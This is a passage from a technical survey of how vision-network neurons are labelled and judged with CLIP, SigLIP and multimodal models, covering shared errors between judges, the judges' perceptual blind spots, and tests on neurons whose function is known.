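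Circularity is harder to see when the labeller and the judge are different models with similar training data. Bouanani and colleagues choose labels with CLIP and score them with SigLIP, so the judge should not share a quirk of one CLIP model, but it might share an error that comes from web captions. If people who post pictures of cats in boxes rarely mention the box, both models will have been trained on few examples that link such pictures to the word "carton".

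A third possibility is that the judge helped to fit the label. Linear Explanations chooses concepts and weights so that SigLIP's concept vectors predict the neuron's activations, which is also what a simulation correlation computed with SigLIP measures. A label could then score well because it reproduces the activations through SigLIP's mistakes. The method tests on held-out images, but this protects only against chance error. Comparisons between methods can also become unfair. With the standard vocabulary, Bouanani and colleagues found an average simulation correlation of 27.6% for Linear Explanations, 24.2% for their own method and 23.7% for CLIP-Dissect. They call Linear Explanations "naturally aligned" with this measure, but they also suggest that its labels may fit the full range of activations better. Either explanation would account for its higher score, so the score can't show which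 is right. When they measured how strongly neurons responded to pictures generated from the labels, their own method scored higher than Linear Explanations on all four sets of neurons. That measure ignores the weaker activations, so it can't show which explanation is right either.

The network under study may be CLIP or a model built on it. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) applies CLIP-Dissect to vision transformers, including CLIP, and keeps only neurons whose similarity score passes a threshold. CLIP therefore labels its own neurons and determines which labels count as trustworthy. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024) describes earlier work that interpreted CLIP's attention heads through CLIP's own image-text space. In one of Bouanani and colleagues' experiments, the features came from a CLIP model, CLIP found the comparison images, and CLIP similarity measured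 how well the proposed labels separated the two sets of images.

In this last case, the judge's errors can match the neuron's activations because those activations help produce the judge's output. Suppose a CLIP neuron fires on cartons and wicker baskets, and CLIP rates baskets as cartons partly because of this neuron. The label "carton" will then score almost perfectly, and nobody will learn from the score that the neuron also fires on baskets. Someone who wants to know what CLIP treats as a carton could reasonably call the label correct, but most readers will take "carton" in its ordinary sense.

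### How often different models make the same mistakes

The size of the shared error s matters most when two different models label and score. Raw agreement is a poor measure of it, since two accurate models will agree on most images simply by being right. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced a correction called error consistency. As Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, set it out, one first computes how often two models would be right together or wrong together if their errors were independent:

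expected = acc₁ · acc₂ + (1 − acc₁)(1 − acc₂)

consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Suppose two judges are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 82% of the questions. If they actually agree on 90%, their consistency is 0.44, and they are both wrong on 5% of the questions. The second judge is then wrong on half of the questions the first gets wrong, instead of one in ten.

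The largest measurements of shared errors cover text only. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models from a leaderboard of 71. When both models in a pair answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies. When one model graded others, it marked wrong answers as correct if it would have made the same mistake, so it overrated models weaker than itself, especially related ones.

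Goel and colleagues found a similar bias with nine judges and 39 models. Judges gave higher scores to models whose answers were more like their own, even after controlling for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version (51% versus 41%).

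Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families classify how pairs of sentences relate, with the majority view of 100 people as the standard. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

independent votes. Kohli measured φ at 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.2 votes. By the same formula, two such judges are worth 1.4. When all nine agreed they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. Differences in how hard the items were explained only a small part of the shortfall.

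Models that produce different kinds of output can also make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language-model judges with Jev, a model that returns only probabilities over a fixed set of answers. On the items where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. This study also used only text.

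There is less evidence for models that take images, and it is less consistent. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) tested 17 captioning models from eight families on about 20,000 questions about pictures. The correlation between two models' accuracy, question by question, averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. By Kohli's formula, two judges from one family count as 1.20 independent votes and two from different families as 1.31, so switching families would help very little. Part of each correlation, however, comes from some questions being harder for every model. *Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports low error correlations between models with different architectures, but on college-level exam questions, which test subject knowledge as well as perception. Bugaud's questions are probably closer to what a judge is asked, such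 as whether a picture contains a carton.

In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) studied when captioning models ignore what is in an image by blurring the region a question was about and measuring how much the output changed. Six models tended to ignore the blur on the same images, with rank correlations averaging 0.51 within families and 0.37 across them. In some cases, three models gave wrong answers with over 99% confidence, and blurring the relevant region made almost no difference. Zhang suggests that the common cause is the image-text training of the models' encoders. This is less convincing because, on images where the output hardly changed, a simple classifier could still detect the blur from each encoder's vectors with 72% to 79% accuracy. Much of the information therefore seems to get lost after the encoder. If so, a captioning model used as a judge may share these errors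 with one used as a labeller, while SigLIP, which has no language model attached, may not.

There is little direct evidence on whether CLIP and SigLIP make the same errors. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) changed an object, colour or number in a caption and recorded how often a model still scored the original higher. OpenAI's CLIP and a CLIP model trained on a different web collection had nearly the same results, at 97% and 98% for the largest changes. SigLIP models did much worse, and one scored the original higher in only 47% of cases where the object had changed. This suggests that SigLIP's errors differ from CLIP's, although the test itself may have put SigLIP at a disadvantage, since 47% is below chance and hard to reconcile with SigLIP's 76% accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Similar error rates also don't prove that two models fail on the same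 images.

Older work on image classifiers suggests choosing a second judge that was trained differently from the first. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared 82 models and found that errors overlapped less as training differed more. Changing the training objective or the data reduced the overlap more than changing the architecture did. CLIP did better on human-made objects, while a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet did better on nature. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) likewise found less overlap between two copies of one architecture trained on different data than between two architectures trained on the same data. By this evidence, a network trained on human annotations would be a more independent check on CLIP than another model trained on web captions, though it would cover fewer concepts.

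### When both models are right

The best reply to the circularity argument is that two models may agree because both are right. If CLIP picks the label "spider web" for a neuron and SigLIP gives that label a high score, the obvious explanation is that the neuron responds to spider webs. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis supports a broader version of this reply. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) summarises the hypothesis as the claim that models converge on a shared representation as they get better at their tasks. If so, good judges would have similar representations because they all represent the world accurately.

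The reply is often correct, but the text studies cast doubt on the broader version, since the more accurate models there also shared more of their mistakes. Convergence on one dataset may not carry over to others either. The 2024 study measured how similarly different models represent the same images, and found that these similarities carried over between datasets less well for image-text models than for models trained on images without labels or captions. Agreement between CLIP and SigLIP on everyday photographs is therefore weak evidence that they will agree on images of skin lesions.

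*VRIQ* (2026), a benchmark of visual puzzles, is a case where both explanations hold. GPT-5.2 drafted the reference descriptions of the puzzles and also judged other models' descriptions. To check for shared bias, the researchers added Claude Opus 4.8 as a second judge, and the two models agreed on 97.4% of 1,045 verdicts. Human annotators agreed with GPT-5.2 on 92.8%, so the models mostly agreed because they were right. But GPT-5.2 differed from the annotators on about 75 verdicts and from Claude on only about 27. Claude therefore sided with GPT-5.2 against the annotators on at least 48 of those 75 verdicts, or nearly two thirds. The annotators may have been wrong in some of these cases. Where they were right, Claude made the same error as GPT-5.2, even though the two models came from different companies.

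Researchers need a standard that comes from neither model to separate the two explanations. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) has three models vote on which cultural values a generated picture expresses, but it also compares their decisions with those of human reviewers on 60 pictures and reports 84.2% agreement. For neuron labels, the most informative images are those that fit one rival label but not the other, such as cartons without cats and cats without cartons, along with combinations that a judge might misread. People can mark these images, and researchers can then look only at those the first judge got wrong. The two judges' agreement is good evidence for the label if the second judge errs on those images no more often than on others, but it adds little if the second judge usually repeats the first judge's error.

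The marks also allow a direct estimate of cov(a, e), which shows whether the errors vary with the neuron's activation enough to change its label. This estimate requires people to mark the losing candidates as well as the winner. In the ten-image example, marks for "cat" would match the judge perfectly, and only marks for "carton" would reveal the three cartons the judge missed.

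## What image-text judges fail to see

Testing judges directly, without any neurons, shows which images they are likely to misread. Most of these tests change one thing in an image or its caption and record whether the judge's score moves in the right direction.

### Word order and relations

*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced ARO, the best-known early test of whether these models are sensitive to word order. A model receives a photograph and two captions with the same words in a different order, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. In 28,748 cases where the wrong caption swapped the attributes of two objects, CLIP chose correctly 62% of the time. In 23,937 cases about relations, it averaged 56% on spatial relations and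 61% on verbs. BLIP, which Describe-and-Dissect uses for captions, reached 88% on attributes, but in the horse example it assigned a probability of 81% to the wrong caption.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues traced the weakness to training. They shuffled the words of the captions in two standard datasets and tested whether models could still match each caption to its image. Most models did nearly as well as with the original captions. CLIP is trained on the same matching task, so a model can do well in training while ignoring word order.

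Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, calculates how little training rewards anything more. Take a simplified loss for an image I with its own caption c and one wrong caption c⁻:

loss = log(1 + exp(−(S(I, c) − S(I, c⁻))))

Suppose the wrong caption c⁻ names the same objects as the correct one, but with their attributes swapped. A model that ignores word order gives both captions the same score S, so its loss is log 2, or about 0.69. A model that pairs attributes and objects correctly can bring the loss close to zero. If such captions are a share π of all wrong captions, the average gain from pairing correctly is at most about π · log 2. With one swapped caption in 10,000, that is 0.00007. CLIP compares each image with thousands of captions at once, so the figure doesn't carry over exactly, but captions of this kind are very rare on the web.

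Lo also gives a check that needs no images. For any image, the scores of two captions can differ by at most the distance between their text vectors. If the vectors of two candidate labels are nearly identical, the judge cannot tell them apart, whatever the neuron does. Across 14 models, this distance correlated with accuracy (r = 0.99) on the different parts of SugarCrepe, a test that pairs each image with a true caption and an altered one.

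Retraining improves the scores. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) reports gains over CLIP of 14.4% on ARO's relations, 5.8% on its attributes and 21.9% on word order. These tests change only the caption. In *CompoSET*, Delisle and Perona (2026) also change the image. They generated 80 scenes and edited each about 22 times, changing one thing each time, such as turning a red tin blue. An edit changes 8% of the pixels on average. A model passes a case only if both correct image-caption pairs score higher than both wrong ones, which would happen one time in six with random scores.

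The table shows results for two-encoder models, in percent. Winoground and MMVP use the same scoring rule as CompoSET, but their paired images differ in many other ways.

| Model | SugarCrepe | Winoground | MMVP | CompoSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| CLIP B/32 | 78.6 | 7.5 | 8.1 | 4.4 |
| SigLIP B/16 | 81.3 | 10.2 | 23.0 | 10.2 |
| SigLIP 2 B/16 | 84.1 | 10.8 | 23.7 | 11.3 |
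| SigLIP 2 SO400M (larger) | 84.3 | 15.2 | 31.1 | 13.9 |

None of the 22 models that Delisle and Perona tested did better than guessing on CompoSET. NegCLIP, a version of CLIP B/32 retrained with reordered captions as extra wrong answers, reached 7.0%.

A model can score below chance without preferring the wrong answer, because one that favours the same caption for both images fails every time. CLIP B/32 does something similar on another test, where it chose "on" in 92.2% of the cases where "on" was correct, but "under" in only 22.3% of the cases where "under" was correct. Such a fixed preference doesn't change a label's correlation with a neuron's activations, but it can determine which label scores highest in a method such as SemanticLens.

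The models can often tell that a colour is present, but not which object has it. When a colour edit gave one object a new colour, they passed between 17.2% and 52.4% of cases. When it swapped the colours of two objects, so that both captions named the same colours, 21 of the 22 models passed at most 5.8%.

These failures mostly cast doubt on labels that name a combination, such as "red bottle", "dog on a sofa" or "cats in cartons", rather than one thing, such as "stripes". For the label "red bottle", the judge may rate a green bottle next to a red cup almost as highly as a red bottle, and its score then can't show whether the neuron responds only to the combination. Long labels are a further problem, since the larger SigLIP 2 model fell from 14.6% to 12.4% when a longer caption described the same edit.

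### Different images with nearly the same vector

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) studied the image side of the problem, using pairs of images that look clearly different to people but have nearly the same CLIP vector. Its benchmark, MMVP, contains 300 simple questions about 150 such pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly, so giving the same answer twice earns no credit. The paper tested captioning models of the time, including GPT-4V and LLaVA-1.5. As Delisle and Perona summarise the result, CLIP's failures carried over to the multimodal models built on it.

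Two-encoder models have since improved on these pairs. In the matching version of the test, the original small CLIP passes 8.1% of them, and the larger SigLIP 2 model still passes only 31.1%.

If two images have the same vector, every label gets the same score on both, however it is worded. This casts doubt on any label that depends on direction or a small visible detail. For example, a neuron might respond to dog heads that face left but not to those that face right. A CLIP judge would probably score "dog head facing left" about equally on both, and the plain label "dog head" could score just as well.

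### Negation, counting and written text

The evidence here on negation is thin. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) reviews earlier tests and concludes that CLIP-style models still handle negation unreliably and that their counting is brittle. A model that treats captions as bags of words would have trouble with negation, since "a street without cars" contains the word "cars". Labels with "no" or "without" are therefore unsafe to score with CLIP-style models.

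*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence on counting that includes current captioning models. It collected 2,876 questions about images, required three people to agree on each answer, and then removed the questions that were too easy for models. A question counts as solved if a model answers it correctly in any of three tries. The best of eight models solved 27.5% of the counting questions. For one picture with 106 rings of the same colour, four models gave totals between 16 and 171.

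Counting errors most affect labels that depend on an exact number, such as "three people". A label like "many small round objects" is safer, because the judge needs only a rough count and many counting errors are small.

Written text causes a different kind of error. One image in Su and colleagues' collection contains the invented word "cirto" in a jagged speech bubble. Four models each read it as "grito", Spanish for "shout", in all three tries. They reported the word the context suggested instead of the letters on the page. The best model solved 45.3% of the questions about the content of text.

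The broad label "text" is probably reliable. Oikarinen and Weng report that CLIP-Dissect correctly found a neuron that responds to text in an early layer of ResNet-152, which MILAN missed. Labels that name a particular word, letter or misspelling are less reliable, because a judge may report the expected word in images where the neuron responds to the actual shapes.

### Parts that the surroundings suggest

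The carton example assumed a judge that overlooks an object. Judges also credit absent objects because their usual surroundings are there. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) tested this for classifiers that describe an image by a list of named concepts before they classify it. The study compared CLIP's average score for the name of a part that belongs to one class, such as the beak of a bird, on three groups of images: images of the class with the part visible, images of the class without it, and images of another class that never has it.

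| Dataset | Part visible | Part not visible | Other class | Cases where images without the part scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI (buildings) | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| CUB (birds) | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

On CUB, CLIP scored the images without a part higher than the images with it in half of the cases, as a score with no information about the part would. On ImageNet, the presence of the part raised the average score by 0.17, while the right class raised it by 4.36. CLIP's score for a part therefore mostly measures whether the image shows the kind of object that usually has the part.

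The way CLIP forms its score makes this possible. Kazmierczak and colleagues write it as a sum over the patches of the image:

S(I, T) = Σᵢ Aᵢ(T) + ε

Here Aᵢ(T) is what patch i contributes to the similarity with text T, and ε is a remainder that does not come from any particular patch. A patch that shows only feathers can contribute to the similarity with "beak", and the sum doesn't record where the contributions came from. The researchers address this by separating the contributions of the object from those of its context. But *BindCLIP* (2026) points out that if each word is simply matched to its most similar patch, two words can be matched to the same patch, so the result shows which things are present but not which belongs to which.

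Labels for parts and for objects with a typical setting are doubtful when an image-text judge scores them. The judge gives "beak" and "bird" almost the same concept vector. If a neuron responds to whole birds, the wrong label "beak" will score about as well as the right one, and a neuron that detects beaks will look no more specific than a bird neuron. The same could happen with "spider" and "spider web", or with "carton" in a picture of a warehouse.

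### Colour, texture and background

Oikarinen and Weng list several of CLIP-Dissect's mistakes, most of them in the first layer of ResNet-152. CLIP-Dissect labeled one neuron there "zebra", though it probably detects stripes, and another "underwater", though it seems to respond to blue. It also missed that a third neuron fires on white backgrounds. In an early layer of ResNet-50, it labeled at least four neurons "snorkeling". MILAN described three of them as responding to green objects or to blue and green ones.

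CLIP can recognise colours. In the same layer of ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect also gave the labels "green", "purple", "red" and "orange", and the models in CompoSET had some success with colour changes. Problems arise when a colour or texture regularly appears with a familiar object or scene.

A neuron in an early layer responds to small regions, but CLIP represents the whole picture with one vector. For a picture of a zebra on grass, that vector has to represent the animal, its stripes and the grass together. Captions on the web usually name the main subject and seldom mention a white background, so training favors representing the zebra over its pattern or the background. The results on bird and building parts fit this explanation, since the main subject determined most of the score there too.

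Captioning models can similarly infer an animal from a pattern. Su and colleagues showed four of them a panda hidden in zigzag stripes. None found the panda in three tries, and five of the twelve answers were "tiger".

Human annotators also described the blue neuron as "underwater". They hadn't learned from web captions, so CLIP's training can't explain their mistake. The likelier cause is the choice of images. If nearly all the pictures that activate the neuron most were taken under water, nothing in them distinguishes the colour from the scene. Replacing CLIP with an independent judge would not fix this, but testing the neuron on pictures of a blue car or a blue wall would, because it should activate if "blue" is right and not if "underwater" is.

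Such mistakes also affect studies that count labels. *From Colors to Classes* sorted CLIP-Dissect's labels for four vision transformers into categories. Colours were the main category in the first layer and had almost disappeared by the last, while objects and living things became dominant. The known errors replace colours and textures with animals, places or activities such as "snorkeling", so the early layers probably contain more colour and texture neurons than the study counted. The trend from simple to complex is safe, because these errors would make it look weaker than it is if they occur mainly in early layers, but the exact share of each category is less certain.

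### Neurons that respond to an absence

Neurons commonly respond to what is missing from an image as well as to what is in it, as Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) show in *What is Missing?*. In all of the cases above, we assumed that a neuron fires because something is in the image. Under the paper's definition, a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the neuron's activation. Such a neuron can be built with only two connections: a negative weight from a neuron that detects the concept, and a positive input from something else.

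The main example is the Irish setter, a dog with a red coat. A network can recognise it partly by the dog's own features and partly by the absence of snouts typical of other breeds. Suppose a neuron computes "red coat" minus "spaniel snout". Like many neurons, it then applies a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

| Image | Red coat | Spaniel snout | Value before ReLU | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
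| Irish setter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Spaniel with a red coat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Black spaniel | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top-activating image is the setter, which has no spaniel snout, so a labeller that uses only top images has no basis for proposing "spaniel snout" as a concept. Including it among a judge's candidates doesn't help if the method picks the highest score, because its correlation with the activations is −0.58, and the method chooses "red coat", at 0.58. That label is only partly right, since an accurate one would be "red coat without a spaniel snout". But a judge that ignores "without" would give the red spaniel a high score for the accurate label.

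Using the full range of activations, as Linear Explanations does, is not enough either. Hesse and colleagues note that for networks with ReLUs, this method uses the values after the ReLU, where the black spaniel and the car both have an activation of zero. Those values can't distinguish an image in which the snout suppresses the neuron from one that contains nothing to activate it.

Their remedy is to look for images that make the value before the ReLU as low as possible. In the example, that image is the black spaniel, and an ordinary judge can name the suppressing concept because the image shows it. Low values alone don't prove that the snout is responsible, since black spaniels differ from setters in other ways. The definition requires comparing the same image with and without the snout.

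### Whether stronger models remove the problem

Large multimodal models do better than CLIP and SigLIP on some of these tests. On 200 CompoSET cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 42.5%, three times the best two-encoder result. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 12.0%, and its answers depended on the order of the options. When it had to choose the image that fits a caption, it was right 76.5% of the time if the correct image came first and 30.0% if it came second. Delisle and Perona corrected for this by asking every question in both orders.

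Using a multimodal model as a judge also takes a lot of compute. SigLIP computes one vector per image and can then score any number of labels against it. A multimodal model has to process the images again for each new question, so testing one label on a probing set of 50,000 images could take 50,000 questions.

Newer models are much more accurate. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people, 316 of them with images. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% correctly on a single try. But across all the models, visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%). In 16% of the failed cases, the error involved a partly hidden or overlapping object, a difficulty that a judge also faces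 when a cat sits in a carton. Claude Fable 5.2 assigned these causes, and a second model, Gemini 4 Carbon, attributed almost the same share to perception (72%).

More reasoning helps little with such errors. Kelly and colleagues wrote each question in four versions and measured how often a model got all four right in four tries each. Raising reasoning effort from low to high increased this figure by 28.5 points on tasks with strict text constraints, but by only 4.9 points on colours and 1.9 on counting.

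For neuron labels, a judge's systematic errors matter more than its random ones. The weakest model in the study, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, answered 68.7% of questions correctly on one try and 83.6% correctly at least once in four tries, so many of its errors were random, and asking each question several times would reduce them. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% and 97.9% on the same measures, so it made few errors but repeated almost all of them on all four tries.

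Different models also tend to fail on the same images. In one group of four similar spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, and that version accounted for 78 of the 89 wrong or missing answers in the group. In an earlier run of HumanSightBench, all eight models failed 461 of the 2,876 questions in all three tries, including 61.8% of the counting questions.

Researchers chose the questions in both benchmarks because models get them wrong, so neither benchmark measures how often a judge errs on ordinary photographs. This selection has a large effect on scores. GPT-6 Astra correctly answers 96.8% of Kelly and colleagues' questions in one try, but only 65.6% of Su and colleagues' questions in three tries. A current multimodal model is probably a good judge of whether a photograph contains a carton in plain view. Agreement among several such models is much weaker evidence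 for labels about number, position or partly hidden objects, and people still need to check the images for those labels.

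## Tests on neurons whose function is known

Researchers know the right label for some neurons in advance, either because the neuron was trained to perform a fixed function or because they built it themselves. They can therefore identify a wrong label even if every available judge would accept it. This lets them measure how often a labeller is wrong, which they cannot do by checking whether two models agree.

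### Output neurons

The last layer of a classifier has one neuron for each class. Training pushes the "sea lion" neuron to be the most active one when a picture shows a sea lion, so the class name can serve as the correct label. Oikarinen and Weng compared CLIP-Dissect with earlier methods by checking the labels each produced against these class names. They point out that this test needs no human raters. It also judges a label against the neuron's actual function, while raters usually see only a few top-activating images.

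A class name gives the intended function, though, which can differ from the actual one. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) reports that YOLOv8, a network that detects objects in street scenes, relies partly on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. A label that mentioned crosswalks would describe YOLOv8's pedestrian output better than "pedestrian" does, but it would match the class name less well.

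CLIP-Dissect gave 95% of ResNet-50's output neurons exactly the right name when its vocabulary was the 1,000 ImageNet class names and its probing set was the ImageNet validation photographs. Guessing would get 0.1% right. CLIP itself picks the right class for a single photograph only about three quarters of the time. The neuron labels are more accurate because each one depends on 100 images, so errors scattered across those images mostly cancel out. Systematic errors, such as CLIP's blind spots, don't cancel, but for these neurons they can account for at most the 5% of labels that were wrong.

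The 95% is probably slightly too high, because Oikarinen and Weng chose their matching rule by its results on these same neurons. Accuracy also depends on whether the probing images show the relevant things. With the same network and vocabulary, it fell to 70.5% with Broden as the probing set and to 46.2% with CIFAR-100.

A second test used a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs. Broden's vocabulary contains the names of 267 of the 365 Places365 classes, so CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection could both choose from that vocabulary and use Broden's images. CLIP-Dissect found the exact name for 58.05% of the 267 neurons (155) and Network Dissection for 43.82% (117), although Network Dissection had people's annotations of the images and CLIP-Dissect had only CLIP's estimates. The two methods also match concepts to neurons in different ways, so CLIP's estimates aren't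 necessarily more accurate than the annotations, but replacing the annotators with CLIP clearly didn't ruin the labels.

### Grading labels with a text encoder

Exact matching works only if the labeller can choose the class name. MILAN writes its own phrases, and most lists of common words don't contain "sea lion". Oikarinen and Weng therefore also measured how close each label was in meaning to the class name. They turned both into vectors with a text encoder and averaged the cosine similarity over the output neurons. They did this with CLIP's text encoder and again with mpnet, a separate model for comparing sentences. Bai and colleagues later used the same two encoders to evaluate Describe-and-Dissect. All the results below are for ResNet-50.

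| Method | Probing set | Vocabulary | CLIP's text encoder | mpnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Broden | Broden | 0.6929 | 0.2952 |
| MILAN | ImageNet | Writes its own | 0.7080 | 0.2788 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | Broden | 0.7393 | 0.4201 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Broden | 20,000 common words | 0.7407 | 0.3945 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | ImageNet and Broden | Writes its own | 0.7598 | 0.4588 |
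| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | 20,000 common words | 0.7900 | 0.5257 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | ImageNet class names | 0.9902 | 0.9746 |

The choice of grader changes one of the rankings. MILAN scores higher than Network Dissection under CLIP's encoder (0.7080 to 0.6929) but lower under mpnet (0.2788 to 0.2952). Both gaps are small, so the two methods are probably about equally good on this test.

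This reversal isn't evidence of circularity, because neither MILAN nor Network Dissection uses CLIP. A similar reversal occurs within CLIP-Dissect. When Oikarinen and Weng replaced Broden's vocabulary with 3,000 common words, the score rose from 0.7393 to 0.7456 under CLIP's encoder and fell from 0.4201 to 0.4161 under mpnet. The labeller was the same both times, so the disagreement must come from how the two encoders compare words.

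If CLIP's text encoder favoured labels chosen by CLIP, CLIP-Dissect's lead over MILAN and Network Dissection should shrink when mpnet scores the labels instead. CLIP-Dissect leads with both encoders, but the raw scores are hard to compare because CLIP's encoder gives even poor labels about 0.7. Its lead over MILAN can instead be measured as a share of the gap between MILAN's score and a perfect 1. With 20,000 candidate words, that share is 28% under CLIP's encoder and 34% under mpnet, so there is no sign of favouritism.

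An experiment by Bai and colleagues suggests the same conclusion. They replaced BLIP's captions in Describe-and-Dissect with words selected by CLIP from the 20,000-word list. The score fell slightly under both graders, from 0.7598 to 0.7583 and from 0.4588 to 0.4465, whereas it should have risen if CLIP's encoder favored words selected by CLIP.

These results rule out only a narrow kind of circularity, because both graders compare a label with the class name without using images. If CLIP failed to recognise cartons and labelled a carton neuron "cat", its text encoder would still register that "cat" and "carton" differ in meaning. A text encoder can repeat only errors about words, such as rating "elephant tree" as close to "African elephant", the kind of error that affected Contrastive Semantic Projection.

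### Naming dogs and birds without pictures of them

The CIFAR-100 experiment is harder to interpret. CLIP-Dissect correctly named 46 of 118 dog neurons (39%) and 22 of 59 bird neurons (37%) without a picture of either animal. Those rates are not far below its 46.2% accuracy for all output neurons with the CIFAR-100 images.

Oikarinen and Weng present this as a surprising strength of the method. Network Dissection could not do it, because a concept that appears in no image always has an IoU of 0. MILAN would be unlikely to do it, because it imitates descriptions written by people, and people don't describe images of dolphins as "heron".

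One explanation is that CLIP and ResNet-50 share some structure. The only information CLIP-Dissect has about a neuron is how strongly it responds to the probing images. Someone who knew that all 118 neurons detect dog breeds and assigned the breed names at random would get about one right. CLIP-Dissect got 46 right, which means that ResNet-50's responses to pictures without dogs carry information about the breed, and that CLIP relates those pictures to the breed names in a similar way. For instance, a neuron for a wolf-like breed might respond more to wolves than to foxes, and CLIP might also rate the wolves as closer to that breed's name.

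The other explanation is that these labels rest on CLIP's associations instead of on visible evidence. No picture in the probing set contains a heron, so the true concept vector *c* for "heron" is zero for every image, which makes cov(a, c) zero too. Any match between the neuron and CLIP's scores for "heron" must therefore come from cov(a, e), the part due to CLIP's errors.

Both explanations can be true, and together they support a key step in the circularity argument. Although CLIP learned from web captions and ResNet-50 from class labels, CLIP's errors still vary with ResNet-50's activations. This led to the right name for 68 of these neurons, but the method returned a wrong one for the other 72 dog neurons and 37 bird neurons. Only the class names distinguish the right labels from the wrong ones. A second image-text model with similar associations might accept the wrong labels too.

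The remedy is to add pictures of herons to the probing set and see whether the neuron responds. Without them, the label "heron" is at best a guess about how the neuron would respond to herons.

### Neurons built with a known function

Almost all output neurons stand for objects or scenes. To test other functions, researchers can build artificial neurons that respond to a chosen concept. Shaham and colleagues built 85 of them to test MAIA. Each one uses Grounded DINO, a detector that finds whatever a short text names. If the text is "tail", the detector draws boxes around tails, a second model called SAM traces their outlines, and the detector's confidence becomes the neuron's activation.

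Some of these neurons respond to one concept, such as "stripes", "blue" or "spiral". Others respond to either of two, such as a dog or an instrument. A third group responds to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. The concepts come from MILANNOTATIONS, a dataset of people's descriptions of real neurons.

MAIA and MILAN described these neurons, and eight interpretability researchers described a quarter of them using MAIA's tools. For each comparison, ten paid judges saw the true label and two descriptions, and picked the description that matched the label better. They preferred MAIA to MILAN in 73% of cases, the researchers to MILAN in 83%, and MAIA to the researchers in 53%. MAIA therefore did about as well as experts with the same tools. But these preferences don't show how often the descriptions were right, since the judges had to choose one even if both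 were wrong.

Li and colleagues developed SAIA, a successor to MAIA that tests its conclusion on new generated images and starts another round of experiments if the results don't fit. They evaluated it on 130 artificial classifiers with planted dependencies, such as a vase detector that gives a lower score unless the vase is ceramic. GPT-4 compared the descriptions with the true dependency. When the dependency was strong, GPT-4 chose SAIA's descriptions over those of three alternatives in 59% to 62% of cases. The alternatives included a version of MILAN and a version of MAIA that used the same underlying language model and tools as SAIA.

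Li and colleagues also built ten classifiers with two planted attributes each, which were harder to label. When both attributes were required, such as a bench that is wooden and on a beach, SAIA found both in four of five cases. When either attribute was enough, it found both in only one of five, probably because it stopped after finding the first. MAIA never found both. Ten classifiers are too few to give precise rates, but labels clearly often name only one of a neuron's two functions.

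Planted functions can also reveal a labeller's biases. Some of the classifiers responded more strongly to aprons worn by women, and others to aprons worn by men. SAIA's descriptions predicted the classifiers' scores less well when the planted dependency went against the usual pattern. Li and colleagues suggest that the language model's existing biases narrowed the explanations it considered. A judge with the same biases might accept the more familiar explanation, but comparing that explanation with the planted rule shows that it is wrong.

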